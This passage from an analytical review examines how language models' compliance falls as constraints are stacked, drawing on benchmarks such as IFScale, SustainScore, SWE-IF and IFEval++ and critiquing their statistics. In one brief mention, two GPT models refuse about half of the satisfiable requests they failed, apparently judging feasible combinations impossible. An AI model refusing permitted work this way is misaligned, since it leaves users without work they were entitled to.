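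Leaving out the impossible pairs, Sonnet did significantly worse on 26 of the remaining 216 pairs (12.0%) than its performance on their parts predicted. The printed 95% confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, excludes this figure. An ordinary interval for 26 out of 216 would run from about 8% to 16%. The printed one is centred near 8%, or 17 to 18 pairs, so it may come from a count made under a stricter rule for significance. Either way, roughly one satisfiable pair in ten clashes, which is below the 15% that Anand and Chattaraj predicted before the experiment. Including the impossible pairs raises the share to 17.7%.

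The clashes are partly the same across models. The rank correlations between the three models' interaction values are positive but weak, ranging from 0.23 to 0.28, so a list of clashing pairs made for one model would be at best a rough guide to another.

### One to twelve constraints that can all be met

Before testing, Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, uses a program to discard any set of constraints that cannot be satisfied together. The program rejects about 32% of sets with four constraints and 98% of sets with twelve. One example asks for a short essay on renewable energy in three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word over eight letters, and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

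Averaged over the 15 models, the constraint-level rate follows a simple curve:

$$\text{rate}(k) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

On average, each added constraint lowers the joint pass rate by 7.8% of its previous value, from 72% at one constraint to 41% at eight and 29% at twelve. Models differ widely around this average. In the table, the decay factor is the share of its joint pass rate that a model keeps with each added constraint, fitted on one to eight constraints. The last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which the joint pass rate falls below 50%.

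| Model | Rate at k = 1 | Rate at k = 8 | Decay factor | Joint rate, all requests | Joint rate under 50% from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 0.973 | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 0.977 | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 0.863 | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 0.944 | 31.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 0.943 | 24.1% | 3 |
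| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 24.5% | 0.859 | 23.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 0.721 | 22.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 23.3% | 0.869 | 18.8% | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 45.9% | 0.951 | 17.3% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 42.7% | 0.935 | 15.0% | 2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 56.8% | 44.0% | 0.956 | 12.6% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 0.947 | 12.4% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 41.2% | 0.953 | 11.6% | 2 |
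| Grok 4.1 | 54.9% | 40.3% | 0.948 | 11.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 0.769 | 7.2% | 1 |

Five models score between 77% and 81% with one constraint, but between 12% and 66% with eight. Differences in ability don't explain all of this spread. Claude 4.7 Opus could write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) per reply, while the other models were limited to 4,096. With the smaller limit, it ranked tenth instead of second. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable requests they failed, apparently misclassifying difficult combinations as impossible.

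Vasileva concludes that competence on one constraint does not predict robustness under many, but her figures are more mixed. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between the rates at one and at eight constraints is only 0.28. It rises to 0.59 without the three models that most often left out the required answer tags. The rank correlation between the rate at one constraint and the joint rate over all requests is 0.94. This makes the single-constraint score look more predictive than it is, because the joint rate includes the one-constraint requests and gives little weight to high loads, where almost everything fails. Still, someone who picked a model from the second column of the table would usually have picked one that completes more requests.

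The type of constraint matters as much as the model. All six below are nearly perfect when they stand alone.

| Constraint | Alone | Average over all loads |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Make the sentences' first letters spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs, each of a minimum length | 100% | 40% |

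As a request gains constraints, pass rates fall about twice as fast for structural constraints, such as counts of sentences and paragraphs, as for constraints on particular words and letters. Anand and Chattaraj also found that compliance declined least for word choice and most for format and length. The savings-account email is at risk of this decline because it limits both the number of paragraphs and the length of every sentence.

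Vasileva proposes that models struggle with whatever they have to keep track of throughout a reply. To measure this, she subtracts each constraint's strict pass rate from a score that gives partial credit, and finds that constraints with a larger gap decline faster (a correlation of -0.58). Her explanation is plausible, but this is weak support for it because the gap depends partly on how generous the partial credit is. For instance, a reply of 48 words earns 0.96 towards a target of 50, while a reply that omits a required word earns nothing.

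### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva's results do not fit well with her argument that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, which would make joint success roughly the product of the separate rates. At eight constraints, the models completed 5.7% of requests, whereas independent failures would give only about 1.5%, even when calculated with a separate rate for each model.

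The same excess appears within single models. Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of constraints at k = 5. If it met each constraint independently, it would satisfy all five in 33% of requests (0.802⁵), but it did so in at least 50%. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% at k = 6 and satisfied all six in at least 50% of requests, compared with an expected 40%.

This result is compatible with an average correlation between failures of only 0.067, because small correlations add up when eight constraints all have to hold. In a beta-binomial model with a 41% pass rate for each constraint, a correlation of 0.067 raises the chance of meeting all eight about sixfold, from 0.08% to about 0.5%. Vasileva also took the median across models for each pair, which hides the few models whose failures cluster strongly.

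Gemini 3.1 Pro is one of them, with a joint rate of 39.4% over all requests and a constraint-level rate of 42.1%. The two rates are close, so it seems to meet either all of a request's constraints or none. Vasileva traces this to missing answer tags, which also made constraints fail together for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only 47% of Gemini's replies had the tags, and those replies tended to meet every constraint.

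That is part of the explanation, but the two percentages are also averaged differently. The joint rate counts each request equally, while the constraint-level rate counts each constraint equally, so long requests weigh more and pull it down. The average request had about five constraints, and Gemini met 51% of the constraints in requests of that length. If every request counted equally, its constraint-level rate would probably be above 50%, and the gap would be at least 11 points instead of 3. There is still clustering, because Gemini completed at least half of its three-constraint requests, and its constraint-level rate of 71.7% on them would imply only 37% if it met each constraint independently.

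### Dozens and hundreds of rules

The earliest large test, IFScale, used one very simple kind of constraint. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing 10 to 500 given keywords. At 500 keywords, the best model included 68% of them. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three patterns of decline. Reasoning models such as o3 made almost no errors up to a critical number of keywords and then declined quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early on.

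These figures are already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that models improved about tenfold in a year, based on a 2026 rerun of IFScale. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, but there is no obvious reason to doubt that models improved. It is less clear how far the improvement extends to other kinds of constraint, because IFScale tests whether models include given words, and that was among the constraints least affected by adding more of them in Vasileva's benchmark.

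Models still struggle with mixed rules at these numbers. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives joint pass rates.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
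|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Compounding alone does not explain the drop in completed requests. If failures are independent, Sonnet 5's result at 10 rules corresponds to a pass rate of 99.4% per rule. At that rate it would complete 77% of requests with 40 rules and 60% with 80, but it completed 24% and none. The added rules were also easier than the five fixed ones, so the average rule became easier as the number grew. The ranking is fairly stable, though. Sonnet 5 and Gemini take the top two places at 10, 20 and 40 rules, and only their order changes.

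Kutomanov removed the shared essay and gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text with a list of rules. Each rule replaced one word with another, so that following one could never make another harder to follow. Over 2,958 requests, the model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct. This is a constraint-level standard, and each request involved about 217 replacements, so a model that gets 95% of them right almost never produces a flawless text.

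### Conflict or accumulation

Anand and Chattaraj attribute the decline to a structured, reproducible set of clashing constraint pairs. Vasileva found almost no pairwise interference and concludes that failures simply accumulate. The two findings rest on different measures, so they contradict each other less than they seem to.

Anand and Chattaraj compare how often a model satisfies two constraints together with how often it satisfies each alone, so their measure detects when one constraint makes the other harder to satisfy. Vasileva's φ measures whether the outcomes of two constraints are correlated in requests of the same length. Both constraints are already present in those requests, so φ can miss this effect. Suppose a word limit lowers the pass rate of a five-bullet rule from 100% to 50%, and the failures on the two are then unrelated. Anand and Chattaraj would count this as a conflict,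 but φ would be zero. Vasileva also removed the worst conflicts before she began.

She also misreads the sign of φ. A negative φ means that replies tend to meet one constraint and miss the other, a sign that the two conflict. She instead expects negative values for pairs that are easier together, and because she finds only one clearly negative pair, she concludes that no choice of constraints can reduce the decline. The scarcity of negative values is good evidence that direct trade-offs are rare in her screened requests, but not that all combinations are equally hard.

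Multiplying the rates explains why joint success falls faster than the constraint-level rate, but it leaves open the main question of why the constraint-level rate itself falls from 72% to 29%. The cause could be subtler conflicts between constraints, or a general decline in performance when the model has more to attend to.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure how much conflict between constraints contributes to failures, in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*. They attached up to ten compatible constraints to 538 questions from IFEval, and the share of constraints that Llama-3.3-70B met fell from 88% at two constraints to 66% at ten. They then tested every pair of constraints from each request separately and built a conflict score from how often the model missed at least one of the two. At ten constraints, the score correlated at -0.37 with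 the model's compliance after a round of rewriting, so conflict measured this way accounts for about 14% of the variation in compliance between requests.

Even this may be an overestimate, because the score does not subtract the difficulty of each constraint alone. Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o hits an exact character count only 62% of the time when given no other constraint, so every pair that includes this constraint would look like a conflict. The average score rises from 0.24 at two constraints to 2.03 at ten, almost entirely because there are more pairs. Divided by the number of other constraints in the request, the score is 0.24 at two constraints and 0.23 at ten. Elder and colleagues nevertheless take the rise as a sign that longer requests contain more conflict. A pairwise score can also underestimate conflict, because it misses conflicts that need three constraints, such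 as limits on words, sentences and words per sentence.

Two results suggest that the number of constraints hurts performance, apart from any conflict between them. Of the three models Anand and Chattaraj tested, GPT-5-mini had the fewest significant conflicts (36, against 41 for Sonnet and 48 for Gemini), yet its performance fell the most. They attribute its collapse to the accumulation of constraints, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim. In Kutomanov's test, GPT-4o mini made more errors as rules were added, although the rules could not conflict. This result comes from one older model on an artificial task, but it shows that adding rules can do harm without conflict.

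Eliav's essay experiment nearly isolates the effect of the number of rules, but not completely. Five rules stayed the same throughout, and most replies to ten rules met all five, while almost no reply to 80 rules did. The number of rules may not explain the whole drop, because dozens of required words also make it harder to stay within a word count. Kutomanov objects more generally that when all the rules govern one text, adding a rule changes the task itself.

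An experiment could separate the effects of load and conflict by tracking one constraint, such as a limit of three paragraphs, across two series of requests. The first series would add constraints unrelated to paragraphs, such as a ban on a rare word, and the second would add constraints that affect them, such as a requirement for five headed sections. The added constraints would have to be equally difficult on their own in both series, and every set would have to be satisfiable. If the model breaks the paragraph limit equally often in both series, load is responsible. If it breaks the limit only in the second, conflict is responsible. An easier first step would be to use Anand and Chattaraj's published replies to redraw their curve for only the satisfiable stacks, at the sizes where enough of them exist.

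On present evidence, the number of constraints probably causes most of the harm when the constraints are compatible, and conflicts matter a great deal when nobody has checked that they are compatible. Dropping or rewording one constraint can fix a conflict, while an excessive number requires cutting constraints or using a better model.

### Remedies

Several of these studies tested ways to recover the lost compliance. The gains are in percentage points, some measured on individual constraints and others on whole requests.

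| Remedy | Study | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the prompt | Anand and Chattaraj | Constraint-level: 11.0 for GPT-5-mini, 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, none for Sonnet 4.6 |
| The model plans before writing | Vasileva | No consistent gain |
| The model checks and revises its reply | Vasileva | Joint: 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5, none for Claude 4.7 Opus |
| Five attempts, any of which may pass | Vasileva | Joint: 22 to 24 at best |
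| Five rewrites, best one chosen by a judge | Elder and colleagues | Constraint-level: 4 at ten constraints for Llama-3.3-70B |
| A different layout for the rules | Eliav | No consistent gain |

For the first remedy, Anand and Chattaraj had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each stack as a numbered checklist that grouped related constraints, merged overlapping ones and noted which to prefer where two conflicted. Each stack needs rewriting only once, however many requests use it. At twenty constraints, the checklist raised GPT-5-mini's score from 20% to 32%. Padding the prompt to the same length or just reordering it gained about one point, so the improvement seems to come from the rewriting itself. Some of it may come from the notes on conflicts, which would be less useful in a prompt without contradictions.

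Across nine models, the weaker ones gained more (the rank correlation between original pass rate and gain was -0.85). This correlation exaggerates the pattern because the gain is the new pass rate minus the original one, so a model that was unlucky in the first run appears to benefit more. Anand and Chattaraj did not compare the rewrite with a prompt carefully written by a competent person, the comparison most users would want.

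Retries help less than they would if attempts were independent, because models tend to repeat the same mistake in every attempt. Vasileva calculates that five independent attempts would have raised joint success by at most 51 to 54 points, more than twice the actual gain. A user also needs some way to recognise the good reply. Elder and colleagues gained 4 points when a language model chose among five rewrites and 8.5 when a program chose, because the language model judged compliance correctly only 73% of the time. Revising a draft worked better than writing five new ones.

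DeepSeek V4 Pro handled more constraints when it had a larger output limit. Its joint rate first fell below 50% at three constraints in the original test, and at five when Vasileva allowed it longer replies but gave it no other help.

Layout made little difference in Eliav's tests, except that Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse at 40 and 80 rules when the rules were written as continuous prose or a table. Its replies then often contained a fragment of its internal checking instead of an essay. Moving the rules from the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) to the user's message changed the constraint-level rate at 160 rules by up to 9 points. The rate rose for two models, fell for two and stayed the same for one. Eliav recommends splitting a prompt across several messages or with a separate checking step once it reaches about 40 rules, but the study did not test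 whether splitting works.

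## Experiments that add demands to questions and code a model already gets right

Researchers can test how well MMLU and HumanEval scores predict performance on compound requests by adding a demand to questions that a model already gets right. They then check whether the model still answers correctly and whether it meets the demand.

### Solved questions combined in one prompt

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, put several unrelated questions from one dataset into a single prompt and asked for all the answers in order. This prompt contains several tasks rather than a compound instruction, but the design isolates the effect of combining questions, because the questions stay the same and cannot conflict.

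For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it had solved in all three attempts when asked alone. A question that a model solves 80% of the time passes this filter about half the time, so they measured accuracy on single questions again in fresh runs and counted the drop from there. They also scored every question separately, which rules out compounding and leaves the load of answering several questions together as the cause of the drop.

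All eight models lost accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points with ten questions per prompt, although it had solved each question three times. If that leaves it at about 93% per question and its errors are independent, it would get all ten right in just under half of the prompts. The models showed no such loss on two datasets that need little reasoning, one of simple facts and one of yes-or-no questions.

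Li and colleagues attribute the losses to shortened reasoning. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers had the open-weight ones name each question as they turned to it, which made it possible to count the tokens spent on each. With k now standing for the number of questions in the prompt, and T(k) for the reasoning tokens spent on one of them,

$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{-0.54}$$

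With ten questions, each gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone, and with twenty, about 20%. The models were not told to reason less, and most replies used less than a quarter of the available space. These percentages are based on the median exponent, and individual exponents ranged from -0.88 to -0.04 across models and datasets. For Qwen3.8 27B, the newest open-weight model tested, the median was -0.15, which means each of ten questions gets 71% of the reasoning it would get alone.

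The model cuts its reasoning by roughly the same share on every question, so it fails first on those that need long reasoning. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on an easy question that needs 200, and 8,000 on a hard one that needs 6,000. At ten questions per prompt, it would use about 290 and 2,300, which is still enough for the easy question but far too little for the hard one.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning on single questions at the length it had used in the combined prompt. Accuracy again fell most on the long-reasoning questions, and it fell further than in the combined prompts, probably because an abrupt cut does more harm than shortening the model plans itself. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because questions that need long reasoning are also harder and might suffer most from any disturbance. The amount of shortening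 also can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. Three successive training stages of OLMo 3 7B shortened their reasoning by similar amounts, yet the last stage, which used reinforcement learning, lost much less accuracy than the first two.

The next table covers whole datasets, including questions that the models sometimes get wrong even when nothing is added to them. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU. The models marked R1 are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

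| Model | MATH-500, alone | MATH-500, six per prompt | Change in tokens per MATH-500 problem | MMLU-Redux, alone | MMLU-Redux, six per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 98.1% | 96.7% | -26% | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 97.6% | 96.4% | -47% | 84.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96.9% | 95.9% | -47% | 89.0% | 85.8% |
| R1 Qwen3 8B | 96.8% | 93.0% | -45% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.9% | 95.6% | -49% | 87.2% | 84.0% |
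| R1 Qwen 7B | 93.0% | 69.8% | -30% | 70.1% | 60.6% |
| R1 Llama 8B | 88.7% | 79.4% | -48% | 75.5% | 58.6% |

Qwen3 8B and R1 Qwen 7B are 3 points apart on single mathematics problems and 26 points apart when each prompt contains six. Shortened reasoning doesn't explain the wider gap, because Qwen3 8B halved its output and its score barely fell, while R1 Qwen 7B shortened its output by less and its score fell 23 points. The power law also fails only for R1 Qwen 7B on MATH-500. Some of that model's loss may come from incorrectly formatted answers. The grading program could not read 2.4% of the combined MATH-500 replies overall, but 32% for the worst pairing of model and prompt size.

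On MMLU-Redux, the four ordinary Qwen models lost only 0.5 to 3.3 points, while the three R1 models lost 9.5 to 17.1. R1 Qwen3 8B often ignored the required answer format, so its loss is partly a failure to follow instructions. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, only on GPQA-Diamond, where its score on the whole dataset fell slightly, from 89.5% to 88.7%, with six questions per prompt.

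The single-question scores still predict the ranking of these seven models well. The rank correlation between the two conditions is 0.93 on MATH-500 and 0.96 on MMLU-Redux, though a high correlation is easy to get when models differ this widely in ability. The single-question scores are much worse at predicting how far each model's score will drop. Different models also fail on different questions. The drops on individual questions correlate at 0.81 between prompt sizes for the same model, but at only 0.24 between models. A user can therefore find out which questions to give a particular model one at a time, but has to repeat the testing for each new model.

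### Requirements attached to knowledge questions

*Evaluating the Instruction-following Abilities of Language Models using Knowledge Tasks* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), from IBM, reports an early experiment that added rules about the answer itself. The researchers added simple instructions to questions from MMLU-Pro and four other datasets with fixed answer options. For example, the model had to write the text of the correct option in capitals, add one to the answer if it was a number, or list only the wrong options in order. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

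GPT-4o chose the correct option 81% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B did so 83% of the time. With the added instructions, their order reversed, with GPT-4o's replies matching 51% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B's 46%. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B started a point apart, at 74% and 75%, but fell to 39% and 28%. Across the 13 models with both scores, however, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.93. Some of that correlation is expected, because a model that gets the question wrong can hardly produce a matching reply.

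These results depend on both whether a model follows an instruction and whether it is able to carry it out. Writing a phrase backwards is hard for a model that processes text in multi-letter pieces, and a missing full stop counted as a failure. Accuracy usually also fell when the instruction did not apply, which is better evidence of a problem. For example, a model might be told to add one to any numerical answer when the correct answer was a word.

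*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on instructions that need almost no extra skill. The models were told to choose a wrong option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. The failure rate is how often a model still gives the ordinary correct answer, counting only questions it gets right under ordinary instructions.

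On a reading test for middle-school pupils, the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters answered 90.6% and 92.8% of questions correctly. When told to choose a wrong option, the smaller model still chose the correct one on 81% of the questions it could answer correctly, and the larger model did so on 25%. Their accuracy scores, only 2 points apart, did not show this difference. At 27 billion parameters, the failure rate fell to 4% on this test and to about 1% on two science tests, so the problem mostly affects small models.

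The setup probably exaggerates the effect as well. On the multiple-choice tests, Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' reasoning and looked only at which letter the model rated most likely, much as the original MMLU procedure does. A model then has to choose a wrong answer without first working out the right one. The wording of the instruction also mattered a great deal. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% over three phrasings of the same instruction, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have followed one phrasing nearly every time and mostly failed to follow another.

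*SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to professional work, and its requirements affect whether a reader can trust the answer. It collects 334 university problems in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics and attaches constraints from a list of ten. One requires the model to give units and include a short check of them. Another requires it to name the approximation it uses, say where it holds, and describe what goes wrong outside that range. The prompt states what evidence the graders require in the answer.

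Strong models gave the correct answer to more than 80% of the problems, but the best joint pass rate was 29.6%. GPT-5.2 met all its constraints on 55% of problems with two constraints, 30% with three, 15% with four and 6% with five. If its failures were independent, its pass rate per constraint would have fallen from 74% with two constraints to 57% with five, so compounding a constant failure rate does not explain the whole drop. Larger sets may contain harder constraints, though. Each constraint also requires several pieces of evidence, so a problem with five constraints has many more than five requirements.

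The grading is strict. When a program could not check a constraint, two language models judged it, and both had to pass it. After Su and colleagues clarified the judging instructions, the two judges' pass rates went from 68.7% and 88.0% to 79.1% and 81.4%. A correct solution that uses units throughout still fails if it leaves out the one-line check. A physicist might accept that solution, but the prompt asked for the check, and a user who needs it in the text would have to add it.

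IFEval scores do little to predict this. Qwen3-8B scored 80.4% on IFEval but met the *SciIF* requirements on about 2% of problems. It also solved only 24% of the problems, so it struggled with the science as well.

### Constraints that the first answer already met

Adding a constraint can make the task itself harder, for example by ruling out the obvious solution. To avoid this, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took their constraints from answers the model had already given. They let a model solve a task without constraints, described features of its successful answer, and then asked for those features. For example, if a model solved a word problem in six sentences with a pair of equations, the new prompt might give the same problem and ask for six sentences and a pair of equations. At least one correct answer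 is therefore known to meet the constraints.

Each new prompt had five constraints, one each on length, keywords, style, method and structure. Programs extracted the first two kinds and a language model described the others. In a manual check of 200 constraints, 195 fitted the original answer. The measure, called SustainScore, is the share of solved tasks that the model solves again:

$$\text{SustainScore} = P(\text{solved with constraints} \mid \text{solved without them})$$

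It ignores whether the model obeys the constraints. A model that disregarded them all and repeated its first answer would score 100%.

Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on mathematics, questions that require several facts, and code. The code set is mainly the full HumanEval set plus 150 other problems. The table shows six of the models, with IFEval scores given as constraint-level accuracy.

| Model | IFEval | Code accuracy without constraints | SustainScore, code | SustainScore, average of three areas |
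|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5 | 77.1 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 78.4 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 64.9 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 82.4 | 76.8 | 92.1 | 82.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have the same code accuracy and are less than 2 points apart on IFEval. With constraints taken from their own solutions, one kept 90% of its solved code problems and the other 51%. (Five of the 21 models have a code accuracy of exactly 77.1%, which is an odd coincidence and may point to a ceiling in the test or a copying error.)

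Across all 21 models, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.64 between IFEval and the average SustainScore. For code alone, the correlation with IFEval is 0.18, while code accuracy correlates with the code SustainScore at 0.49. The ordinary coding score therefore predicted this kind of robustness in code better than IFEval did, though neither predicted it well.

The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. Qi and colleagues ran a control in which they reworded math problems to match the length of the constrained prompts without adding any constraints. Scores fell by 2 to 7 points, which they describe as negligible. The average drop over six models was 5.4 points, about half the 10.6-point average drop with constraints. The likely reason for the drop without constraints is that the set includes problems the model solved by luck and would fail under any change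 of wording, since one success was enough to admit a problem. Li and colleagues required three successes and then measured again, which protects much better against this. Qi and colleagues ran the control only on mathematics, and the largest losses are on code.

Some of the remaining loss also comes from how answers are presented. Models that reason at length often solved a mathematics problem correctly but left out a unit or changed the answer's format, so the automatic grader marked the answer wrong. A constraint is also not always easy to meet just because the first answer met it, since writing exactly 43 words on purpose is harder than doing so by chance.

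Even so, one of their experiments is hard to dismiss. They required answers to mathematics problems to include between 1 and 16 keywords. On average, eight models included more than 94% of the keywords but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved without the requirement. The models would have scored near-perfectly on IFEval's checks. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five keywords.

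Training may explain part of the difference between models. Qi and colleagues found that, on mathematics, models trained with reinforcement learning tended to keep more of their performance than models trained on long written solutions. This fits the OLMo results and the weakness of the R1 models in combined prompts. R1 Qwen 32B is an exception, with one of the best code scores.

### Style rules on working code

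Programming suits these experiments because unit tests show whether the code works and other programs can check how it is written. The extra rules are mostly about form, as in StyleMBPP and the HumanEval problems with multiple added constraints.

In *SWE-IF*, called *Vibe Checker* in an early version, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) chose 30 rules, mostly from a widely used Python style checker. The rules include limits on line length and on the number of branches per function, and a standard format for documentation. The researchers discarded rules that one strong model met more than 90% of the time without harming its code, so low pass rates are partly by design. They then added five relevant and compatible rules to each of 1,140 practical programming problems and 1,055 contest problems.

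The table gives results for six of the 31 models on the practical problems, with all the rules in one prompt.

| Model | Pass@1, no rules | Pass@1, five rules | Compliance, one rule | Compliance, all five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 51.1% | 52.1% | 88.8% | 46.8% |
| o4-mini | 52.3% | 47.3% | 84.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.8% | 51.6% | 84.9% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 45.6% | 82.9% | 34.4% |
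| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.4% | 49.7% | 82.2% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.2% | 46.2% | 85.0% | 30.2% |

o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2 each met a single rule 85% of the time. Multiplying that rate across five rules predicts that each would meet all five 44% of the time. o4-mini reached 41%, and the other two reached 35% and 30%. Compounding explains most of the fall from 85%, while the added difficulty of handling several rules at once explains most of the difference between the models. o4-mini also lost 5 points of correctness, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2 kept their code working but broke more rules.

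Correctness fell less than compliance. Zhong and colleagues report that with five rules, models lost an average of about 6% of their original pass rate, or roughly 3 points on the practical problems. In their figures, Claude 4 Opus did slightly better with the rules than without, although they write that the pass rate fell for all models. Changes of a point either way could be chance. The drop was often larger on contest problems, where Kimi K2 went from 63.6% to 53.2% and o4-mini from 81.0% to 71.0%.

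The researchers also compared their measures with programmers' votes on LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' replies. Compliance with a single rule matched the models' ratings better than pass@1 did on the practical problems, while pass@1 matched better on contest problems. A weighted mix of the two matched best on both, but the researchers chose the weights on the same data, so the mix could not have done worse than either part. The votes also don't measure whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

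*IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored correctness and compliance with instructions separately in eight programming languages. Of the established models, DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct code most often, at 43.1%, but complied with the instructions only 18.8% of the time. GPT-4.1 was correct 36.8% of the time and compliant 23.0%. A developer choosing between them by correctness would have picked the less compliant model. Yang and colleagues conclude that compliance lags far behind correctness, but the comparison is uneven because each problem has 2 to 15 constraints and they had removed questions that many models could answer. In shell scripts, GPT-4.1 was compliant more often than it was correct.

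The kind of rule matters at least as much in code as in prose. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) reports 73.6% compliance with constraints on the programming environment and 33.0% with constraints on code quality. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models meet more than 99% of constraints that agree with their usual way of writing code, and about 9 percentage points fewer of those that go against it. A house style that departs from common practice may therefore be a harder test than a longer list of ordinary conventions.

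### Correct and compliant in the same reply

Neither the correctness rate nor the compliance rate shows how often a user gets code that both works and follows the rules. Given five rules, Claude 4 Opus wrote working code for 52% of the practical problems and obeyed all the rules on 47%. If the two outcomes are independent, about 24% of its programs do both. The true share could be anywhere from zero, if no program does both, to 47%, if every program that obeys the rules also works.

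Adding constraints led to fewer correct answers in the keyword experiment and on the contest problems. The best evidence that solving a problem can also reduce compliance comes from a second condition, in which Zhong and colleagues let the model solve the problem first and then gave it the five rules one at a time. GPT-5's compliance on practical problems rose from 34% to 49%, so doing both in one pass had probably lowered its compliance, though the extra rounds of revision may also have helped. Its code passed slightly less often, at 44% instead of 46%, and across all models the average loss of correctness rose from about 6% to 9% of the original pass rate.

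Training can produce the same conflict. When Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on IFEval-style data, its average on three MMLU science subjects fell from 63% to 47%. Training it on their own problems, where it was rewarded for giving a correct solution and the required evidence together, raised the MMLU average to 67% and IFEval by about a point. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that the conflict depends on how developers train a model.

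A user who needs replies that are correct and meet every constraint should count the replies that do both, and should also run the same tasks without the constraints. Without that second run, a low count could mean that the model cannot do the task, that it does not follow the constraints, or that it can do either one but not both together.

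## Whether IFEval scores survive new wording and new constraints

IFEval is the most promising predictor of the three benchmarks because it is the only one that measures compliance. If its scores reflect a general ability to follow instructions, they should hold up on reworded prompts and on program-checkable constraints outside IFEval's 25 types. Researchers have tested both cases.

### Ten versions of each prompt

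To build IFEval++, Dong and colleagues had a language model write nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts, three of each kind in the table. The table's examples are based on a prompt for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep.

| Kind of variant | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Only the wording | A "blog-style article", still at least 400 words long |
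| Distractor | The prompt gains a compatible constraint that nobody scores | Also use plain text with a blank line between paragraphs |
| Reconfiguration | The value of a constraint or, if it has none, the task | Around 450 words instead of at least 400 |

A model solves a group only if it passes the original and all nine variants. Dong and colleagues call the share of groups it solves reliable@10. In general,

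$$\text{reliable@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

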